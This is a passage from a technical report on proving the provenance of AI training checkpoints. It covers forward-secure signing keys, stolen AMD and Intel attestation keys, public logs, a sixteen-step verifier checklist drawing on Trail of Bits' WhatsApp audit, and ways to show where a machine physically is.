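Renewing the key every 20 checkpoints limits how many statements a thief can sign with one key. Erasing the last key after checkpoint 200 leaves no key in memory to steal, but it does not affect copies made earlier.

Physical attacks may also undermine erasure. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that uses a device on the memory bus to replay old encrypted data. In principle, this could put an erased key back into the memory of a running VM. The VM should therefore shut down soon after erasing its key. Later guests have their own memory encryption keys, so the old data should be useless to them.

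### One public key, many private keys

Each renewal needs a new attestation report and a new membership list. A forward-secure signature scheme keeps the same public key for the whole run while the private key changes. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) constructs one in which someone who steals the current private key can't sign for earlier periods.

The example run could use a simple version with one period per checkpoint. At launch, the signing program chooses a random value, seed(1), and computes

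private key i = H( "key" ‖ seed(i) )

seed(i+1) = H( "next" ‖ seed(i) )

for all 200 checkpoints. It builds a Merkle tree over the 200 public keys and puts the root in the key description, where the single public key would otherwise go. It then erases everything secret except seed(1). To sign statement i, it uses private key i and attaches the matching public key with its inclusion proof. Finally, it computes seed(i+1) and erases seed(i) and private key i.

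A thief who reads the memory after statement 130 finds only seed(131) and can't run the hash function backwards to recover earlier seeds. The proof's 8 hashes and the public key together add 288 bytes to each signature.

Blockchains already use tree-based schemes of this kind. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), one of them also works with ML-DSA keys at the leaves. More complex schemes can handle far more periods. *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (2025) gives the example of Pixel, whose private key would be 43 KB for 136 years of one-second periods.

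Forward security doesn't protect later statements, so the thief with seed(131) can sign statements 131 to 200. *Prefix Puncturable Signatures with Smaller Signing Key from HIBS* (2026) adds that forward security protects whole periods rather than individual messages. This limitation matters little when each period has only one checkpoint.

Forward security also helps against a dishonest signer. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) warns that signers might leak their own keys to disown a document. A developer who regretted releasing a model could do the same and call the checkpoint statement a forgery. With a forward-secure key, the developer could not credibly use a leak after checkpoint 130 to disown checkpoint 100.

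### A stolen vendor key

AMD's first SEV chips each had one fixed key for signing attestation evidence. The researchers behind *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) extracted this key from three processors. Updating the firmware couldn't repair the damage, because the key stayed the same. For SEV-SNP, AMD introduced a chain of secrets, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe. In simplified form:

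secret(255) = root seed

secret(v−1) = H( secret(v) )

Firmware version v gets a value derived from secret(v). Someone who breaks into version 10 can compute the secrets for versions 9 and below, but not for version 11, so an update restores security. This is useful because firmware flaws occur. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from late 2025 for several generations of server chips, including the recent EPYC 9005 series.

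The chain doesn't help if an attacker gets the root seed, which yields the key for every version. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) showed that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its secrets, and described attestation as broken on the first three generations of AMD's Zen server processors. Shen and Qin then extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They used a flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the Secure Processor, and a second flaw to obtain the seed.

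AMD's security brief on the first flaw, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls it a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and states that it doesn't work on later firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the second flaw, because an attacker must first exploit the older one.

This response is reasonable for an owner who keeps a machine up to date and controls who can change its firmware, but it doesn't solve the problem for checkpoints. Shen and Qin assume that a hostile host can reinstall old firmware, and a developer that owns its machines can do the same. Verifiers would normally rely on the attestation report to detect old firmware, but the stolen seed lets the developer forge that part of the report too. A cautious verifier should therefore give reports from Milan chips little weight when the developer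 controlled the machines.

Each stolen seed produces reports that name only one chip, so verifiers can refuse that chip once they know about the theft. They can't do this with an alternative key that AMD provides for cloud companies because, according to Asad and colleagues, its certificates don't identify the chip.

The theft can also happen long before the run. Shen and Qin note that the TEE.fail attack exposed the key behind attestation on Intel TDX machines. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that someone could steal the key from a secondhand processor months or years before its new owner installs it.

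### A false report without a stolen key

An attacker may be able to get a false report signed without stealing the vendor key. In the Mior attack, researchers at ETH Zurich interfered with the Secure Processor while it was setting up SEV-SNP's memory protections. They then copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, and the hardware signed reports describing the harmless one. In all 1,000 attempts of another test, they could read and change a VM's memory, which would expose a signing key.

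The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware. An outsider would find that control hard to get, but a developer that trains in its own data center already has it. The researchers tested one recent Zen 5 chip. The Hacker News reports that AMD listed a fix in its SEV firmware, dated August 12, and planned to send server makers platform firmware in December. The attack should stop working on a machine once it has the fix, but a stolen root seed remains useful for as long as verifiers accept the chip.

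### Recording when a signature existed

A trusted timestamp is a signed message from an outside authority stating that it received a given hash at a given time. If the VM gets one for each signed statement, someone who steals the key next year can't get a timestamp from this year for a forged statement. But an operator could get timestamps for two versions of statement 120 and later show only the more convenient one. The authority could also backdate a timestamp or lose its own key.

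A public append-only log makes rival versions visible. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the root along with the time and the number of entries. For a log with a billion entries, an inclusion proof, which shows that a given entry is in the log, needs about 30 hashes, or just under 1 KB. Readers can also request a consistency proof, which contains hashes they can use to recompute both an old root and a newer one. This shows that the newer log still contains all the older entries in the same order.

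If the log's operator inserted a backdated entry, it couldn't give a valid consistency proof to anyone who had kept an earlier root, such as an independent witness.

The log has to include the attestation reports, key descriptions and membership lists as well as the checkpoint statements. Otherwise, someone with stolen vendor keys could invent a whole run, with new signing keys and forged launch reports, and claim that it took place last year.

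Logging a statement doesn't show that it is true. A developer that already had the necessary keys at launch could log false statements on schedule. But it would have to commit to a particular set of weights each time, so it couldn't wait a year, choose a model to pass off as the product of the run, and then write a history to match.

### A theft discovered at checkpoint 150

Suppose the example run has just reached checkpoint 150. The developer finds that an intruder has controlled the hypervisors since shortly after checkpoint 130. The intruder has read all 8 signing keys through a side channel, but hasn't changed the software in the VMs or stolen a vendor key. The statements that a stranger can still trust depend on the precautions the developer took:

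| Precaution | Statements that survive |
|---|---|
| One key per machine, no log | none |
| One key per machine, with a trusted timestamp for each statement | 1–130, unless rival versions also have timestamps |
| One key per machine, with a public log | 1–130 |
| Forward-secure key, no log | 1–130 |
| Key renewed every 20 checkpoints, no log | 1–140, if the reader has all the renewal reports |

If one key signs every statement and there is no log, an intruder who steals the key can rewrite the whole history. They sign a new statement 1, link a false statement 2 to it, and continue through statement 150. The forged and original chains both have valid signatures and lead back to the same attestation reports, so a newcomer can't tell which is genuine. Someone who saved statement 130 before the theft can still use its hash links to check the 129 statements before it.

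With a log, statements 1 to 130 have entries from before the theft. Statements 131 to 150 are probably genuine too, because the VMs wait for a receipt from the log after each statement and would have stopped if the intruder had logged a false one first. But a stranger who distrusts the developer can't rely on this, because a developer with copied keys could have shut down the VMs and signed the rest itself.

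Renewal does slightly better here because the hardware-signed report for the eighth key covers statement 140. Without that report, a reader could mistake false statements signed with the stolen seventh key for the real ones.

The developer should fix the flaw and restart with new keys from the last checkpoint that survives. Going back to checkpoint 130 means repeating 20 checkpoints, or 5 to 10 hours of training.

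All of this depends on when the theft happened. The developer may be the only source for that date, because a log dates only the statements. If the intruder could have had access since launch, a careful verifier should doubt every statement in the run.

Theft of the chips' root seeds would be worse. The intruder could forge the launch and renewal reports, so without a log, no signed statement could be trusted, even if the key were forward-secure or renewed. Statements logged before the theft could still be trusted.

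### When the algorithm weakens

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased AI models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and report that the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, do not have these weaknesses. They do not name the affected algorithms, so the statement is not evidence that attackers can forge attestation reports or Ed25519 signatures.

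Developers should still plan to replace their algorithms, because people may rely on a checkpoint signature for many years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency considers the ability to replace cryptography as important as its strength, since systems bought today may keep the same cryptography for years. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the agency also warned that some new equipment may be impossible to secure later. This could include a server that can sign reports only with ECDSA.

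SecurityWeek reported that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function when checking signatures on microcode updates. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and compromise confidential VMs protected by SEV-SNP. AMD fixed this with an update.

The developer can list both an Ed25519 key and an ML-DSA key in the key description and have the signing program sign every checkpoint statement with each. Verifiers must require both signatures, because otherwise an attacker could forge only the weaker one.

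Using both also guards against a failure of ML-DSA. Anthropic has separately found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack currently needs vastly more computation than older ones, but expects improvements. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support and encourages combining algorithms based on different mathematics. At the highest level, an ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes, so 1,600 signatures would add about 7.4 MB to the example run.

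The developer can't replace the algorithm that the chip uses to sign attestation reports, but it can log the reports while that algorithm is still secure. If attackers learned to forge ECDSA signatures in 2030, a report logged in 2026 would remain credible as long as the log's hash function was still secure and the log's operator had signed the log's root with a new algorithm before the old one failed.

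## What must a verifier check?

Someone who has downloaded checkpoint 120 of the example run can verify it in 16 checks, starting with AMD's root certificate and ending with the weights. The order matters because, as Arko and Asad point out for Kettle, each check means something only if the previous one passed. A verifier that omits a comparison can accept a false chain even when every signature in it is valid.

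Real verifying software sometimes misses comparisons. The security company Trail of Bits audited the confidential VMs in which Meta runs AI models on WhatsApp messages. That system doesn't train models, but it relies on the same kinds of AMD and NVIDIA evidence. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, including 8 of high severity, and several of the 28 are missing checks. Meta fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed 4 more before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

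### The files

To keep the example simple, assume that each machine still has the signing key it created at launch, that an auditor supplied the nonces, and that the signing program runs at privilege level 0. The developer publishes these files:

- for each of the 8 machines, the attestation report, the chip's certificate, the evidence from its 8 GPUs, and the 173-byte key description, which includes the hash of the GPU evidence
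- the job configuration
- the membership list with its 8 signatures
- statements 1 to 120, each with 8 signatures
- the 140 GB of weights, and the 32-byte root for the rest of the checkpoint

The verifier has to get several values from sources that the developer doesn't control: AMD's and NVIDIA's root certificates, their revocation lists, the minimum firmware versions, the expected measurement M, the auditor's nonces and the public log's records. If the developer supplied M as well, a match would show only that the developer's files agree with one another.

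It makes sense to check the evidence before downloading the weights, because the evidence is about a megabyte and the weights take about three hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

### The chip and its signature

The verifier repeats these four checks for each of the 8 reports:

1. Compare AMD's root certificate with a pinned copy, meaning one that the verifier already had, for instance bundled with the verifying software. Then check that the root key signed the intermediate certificate and the intermediate key signed the chip's. Without the pinned copy, an operator could invent a root and every certificate below it, and wouldn't need an AMD chip at all.
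2. Look up the certificates in AMD's revocation list. Otherwise, the verifier could accept a report signed with a key that AMD has already disowned.
3. Hash the first 672 bytes of the report with SHA-384 and use the chip's public key to check the signature that follows them. Otherwise, anyone could take a genuine report and overwrite its measurement.
4. Compare the TCB version in the report with the one in the chip's certificate, and then with the minimum. Otherwise, a machine with old, flawed firmware could pass as an updated one.

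WhatsApp's software read the TCB version from the report but did not check it against the certificate. Trail of Bits explains that an attacker who controls old firmware can write any version into a report, but the certificate still shows which version the signing key belongs to.

The TCB field packs separate version numbers for components such as the bootloader and the microcode. Asad and colleagues warn that newer chips arrange these numbers differently, so the verifier has to read them according to the chip's family. The newest report format also records which security fixes were active at launch and when the guest requested the report.

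Revocation lists can miss compromised chips. In 2025, Trail of Bits found that keys extracted from AMD chips were freely available online and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. A careful verifier therefore also needs a list of acceptable chips. It should check that list for the chip ID in AMD's certificate, not the one in the report, because someone with a stolen key can write any ID into the report.

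Intel's chain has an extra link, the Quoting Enclave, which a verifier must also check correctly. NIST's vulnerability database describes a flaw in dcap-qvl, a library for checking Intel quotes. The library read a file that identifies the genuine Quoting Enclave but didn't check the file's signature, so an attacker could name their own enclave in the file and sign any quote with it. Version 0.3.9 fixed the flaw.

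### The contents of the report

A valid signature proves only that a genuine chip produced the report. The next five checks compare the report's contents with what the verifier expects. Byte positions count from 0 and come from a draft standard, *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024).

| Check | Bytes | Expected value | False chain that passes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
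| 5. Guest policy | 8–15 | debugging and migration off | The right image in a debug VM, where the host reads the signing key from memory |
| 6. Privilege level | 48–51 | 0 | Training code at level 2 attests a key of its own |
| 7. Platform information | 64–71 | memory alias check completed | A machine with doctored memory, where a second address leads to the guest's data |
| 8. Report data | 80–143 | SHA-512 of the key description | A genuine report published next to a key from someone's laptop |
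| 9. Measurement | 144–191 | M | A genuine report from altered software |

The policy is a row of separate bits, and the verifier can use a mask to pick out the ones it cares about. Debugging is bit 19, so the comparison is

policy AND 0x80000 = 0

Several other settings make it harder for the host to learn the signing key. This table combines the recommendations of Trail of Bits with one from Asad and colleagues, on moving pages:

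| Setting | Recommended value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | off | The host could read the guest's memory |
| Migration agent | not allowed | Another VM could receive the guest's memory |
| Ciphertext hiding | required | Patterns in encrypted memory can reveal data |
| Moving the guest's pages | not allowed | It helps the host find such patterns |
| Power readings | disabled | Power use can reveal secrets |
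| CXL memory devices | not allowed | A malicious device could replay old data |
| 256-bit memory encryption | required | It is stronger than the 128-bit version |
| Single processor socket | required | Two sockets may allow more side channels |
| Two threads per core | not allowed | Programs that share a core can spy on each other |

Few machines will satisfy the whole list. Meta enforced the debugging and migration settings, but reported that its kernel didn't yet support most of the others. Servers with eight GPUs often have two processors, so requiring a single socket could leave much of the machine unused. A verifier should always require the debugging and migration settings. If the developer owns the machines, the alias check and the ban on CXL memory matter nearly as much, because the developer can install any memory.

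### The key, the GPUs and the other machines

The report data now matches the key description, so the verifier can rely on what the description contains.

10. Decode the key description. The purpose must be "checkpoint-key", the job must be "run-70b-01", the nonce must be the auditor's, and the configuration hash must match the published file. Without the purpose check, the operator could substitute a key that the same image had attested for network connections, which the training code may be free to use.
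11. Hash the GPU evidence and compare the result with the hash in the key description. Then check each GPU's nonce, its certificates up to NVIDIA's root, its confidential mode and its firmware measurements. All 64 device identifiers must differ. Otherwise, an unprotected device could have supplied the weights.
12. Check that the membership list has 8 entries, that its keys and report hashes match the files, that all 8 machines signed it, and that the certificates belong to 8 different chips. Otherwise, the operator could mix in machines from a second copy of the job.

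WhatsApp's software accepted proofs from any of several logs of approved software without checking which log they came from, a flaw much like a missing purpose check. According to Trail of Bits, an engineer could have entered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log, or sent a request to a genuine machine of the wrong type.

Trail of Bits also rated the lack of a GPU check in that system as a high-severity issue. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the VM now compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values at start-up and shuts down if they don't match. The validation code also contains a fixed list of the start-up firmware versions that Meta uses. Without this list, a host could choose an old version that is genuine but flawed. A training image should make the same checks before the first training step, so that a verifier can later repeat them from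 the stored evidence.

### The statement and the weights

13. Verify the 8 signatures on statement 120 with the keys in the membership list. Otherwise, anyone could have written the statement.
14. Check the statement's fields. The purpose must be "checkpoint-statement", the sequence number 120 and the step 30,000, and the job, configuration hash and membership list must match the files. Otherwise, the operator could present a genuine statement from another run, or from checkpoint 20.
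15. Hash signed statement 119 and compare the result with the hash in statement 120, then continue back to statement 1. Check that the public log has the same statements. Otherwise, the operator could leave out a checkpoint or show different people different versions of the run.
16. Recompute the weights root from the downloaded files, combine it with the published root for the rest of the checkpoint, and compare the result with the signed checkpoint digest. Otherwise, the developer could publish flawless evidence next to a different model.

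On a machine with two virtual processors, hashing the weights takes about 20 minutes, going by Sigstore's older benchmarks.

Meta hashed the contents of some of WhatsApp's files, including model weights, in order of file name but left the names out of the hash. Trail of Bits showed that someone could rename the files without changing their order, so that the system loaded the wrong content for a given purpose while the digest stayed the same.

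The false chains above would make a good test suite. Trail of Bits concludes that testing with malicious inputs would have caught many of WhatsApp's problems. An auditor could publish evidence bundles for the example run, each with one deliberate fault. Nobody should rely on a verifying program that accepts any of them.

### Learning the right measurement

The most direct way to learn M is to rebuild the image from its source code. Asad and colleagues describe a tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes the expected measurement from the firmware, kernel, initial file system, kernel command line and number of virtual processors. The rebuilt files must match the originals byte for byte, so a timestamp in one program or a dependency without a fixed version is enough to change M.

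Meta couldn't offer reproducible images at the time of the audit, and someone was compiling the start-up firmware by hand. Trail of Bits describes how an engineer could have exploited this by replacing the firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel files' 32-byte hashes. The new measurement would have gone into the public log as part of an ordinary update. The engineer would then have needed only about 4 billion attempts to find a malicious file whose hash starts with the right 4 bytes. Meta has since automated its builds and is working toward making them reproducible.

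Most people won't rebuild an image, so they need a list of reference values from someone who has. Arko and Asad suggest one entry per software release, with the platform and the firmware level it requires, and note that a third party could publish a signed list. Glaze's draft, which expired in 2025, defines a machine-readable format for these values. The WhatsApp app compares measurements with a log that Cloudflare runs, much as Apple's devices check PCC nodes against a public log.

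Whoever maintains the list of accepted images must also remove those with known flaws. The WhatsApp app originally accepted old log entries indefinitely, so Meta could have gone back to running a vulnerable image after releasing a fix.

On SEV-SNP, a verifier can instead rely on someone who approves launches. Before the example run, the auditor computes M and signs an identity block, a small structure containing M and the required policy. The operator supplies the block at launch, and the AMD Secure Processor compares it with its own measurement and the VM's actual policy. If either differs, the processor refuses to start the VM, whereas an ordinary verifier would discover a wrong image only after it had started.

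Every report from the VM then contains a hash of the auditor's public key, in bytes 224 to 271. A reader who trusts the auditor can check this hash against the auditor's key instead of checking M. The reader must make this comparison because the Secure Processor accepts a block signed with any key, including the operator's. Glaze adds that a verifier shouldn't reuse the values from one identity block to judge other reports.

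M also has to cover everything that can change how the VM behaves. Trail of Bits found two host-supplied inputs that Meta's measurement didn't cover. One was a configuration file, supplied after the hardware had computed the measurement, with a setting that could make the VM load a malicious library. The other was a set of tables describing the VM's hardware, which could give a fake device access to the guest's memory. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain, and its bootloader verifies the tables. In the example run, the job configuration also arrives after boot, so a reviewer should confirm that it can't name extra programs or libraries to load.

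### Where the machine is

All 16 checks could pass for a machine in the developer's own workshop, where the developer has time to attack the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation shows what code is running but not where, and that equipment for recent physical attacks costs less than $1,000. Asking for separate evidence of location isn't enough, because an operator could run the VM at home and forward the location queries to a genuine machine in a cloud data center, much as CPU and GPU reports from different machines can be spliced.

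Their proposal ties the VM to the host's physical TPM. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centers. On a rented Intel machine, the binding works as follows:

1. At start-up, Intel's measured-launch feature records hashes of the host's hypervisor and a virtual TPM in the physical TPM's registers.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
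3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its report data.
4. The verifier checks the cloud company's certificate, both TPM signatures and the VM's quote, and compares the boot measurements recorded by the TPM with those in the quote.

If the operator forwards the TPM requests to a machine with a different key or different software, the comparison fails. But Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that two machines running the same software have the same register values, so they rely on the TPM's certificate and the processor ID in the quote to identify the machine. A cautious verifier should therefore also look for evidence that the TPM and the processor belong together.

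Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and formally proved that the design prevents forwarding, assuming that the attacker controls only software. The design doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime registers it needs. It also assumes that a cloud company has too much to lose from attacking its own hardware. In a developer's own data center, an outside authority would have to certify the machines and seal them in tamper-evident cases.

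*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that the hardware is in an identifiable provider's facility. Some versions are simpler than the TPM design. According to Flashbots, Google has a public registry in which a verifier can look up the platform ID from a TDX quote's certificate. Intel lets a machine's owner sign a statement of ownership, and Meta publishes the identities of its approved hosts in an outside log. An alliance is also building a shared registry, and one member company, zkVerify (2025), reports that members attested the first five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb.

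For checkpoints, looking up the processor's ID in a registry is probably more practical than a TPM check. The ID is already part of the attestation evidence, so there is no separate TPM response to forward, and a reader can look it up years later if someone has kept a dated copy of the registry. However, a registry doesn't show which hypervisor a machine runs, and a malicious hypervisor can help with side-channel attacks.

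### Live and later verification

An auditor at launch can do things that a later reader can't:

| Question | Auditor at launch | Reader a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report new? | Chooses the nonce | Relies on the auditor or the log |
| Was the certificate valid? | Checks today's date | Checks the date in the log |
| Is the firmware safe? | Knows the flaws found so far | Also knows the flaws found since |
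| What if a file is missing? | Asks the VM for it | Has to do without |

The auditor can also ask for a value that shows the VM started after the request. In Kettle's process for secret source code, the customer sends a nonce, and the host must enter it in a separate field, the host data, before the VM boots. Every report from that VM then contains the nonce, and a VM that was already running can't have it. The host could still start two VMs with the same nonce.

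WhatsApp's original design had no nonce, so a thief could have used a stolen key on any computer, as with RA-TLS. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each new connection in the report. Someone who reads stored evidence later can't supply a new random value, so they have to rely on the log entry from the time of the run instead.

Readers would need the log even if the VM had a trustworthy clock, because a thief with the signing key could write any date in a statement. Meta's VMs get an authenticated time over the network when they boot, then keep time with an AMD counter that the hypervisor can't influence. A training VM could use such a clock to refuse an expired image and to date each statement.

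Anyone verifying an old run must also decide whether to apply today's minimum firmware version or the minimum from the time of the run. Applying today's minimum will eventually mean rejecting every old run, while applying the old one means ignoring flaws that an attacker may have known about before AMD did. A reasonable rule is to apply the old minimum but reject the run if a flaw found since would have let the operator read the signing key or forge an attestation report.

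To make this possible, the auditor should save the revocation lists, NVIDIA's reference values and the relevant registry entries on the day of the launch, and put a hash of them in the log.
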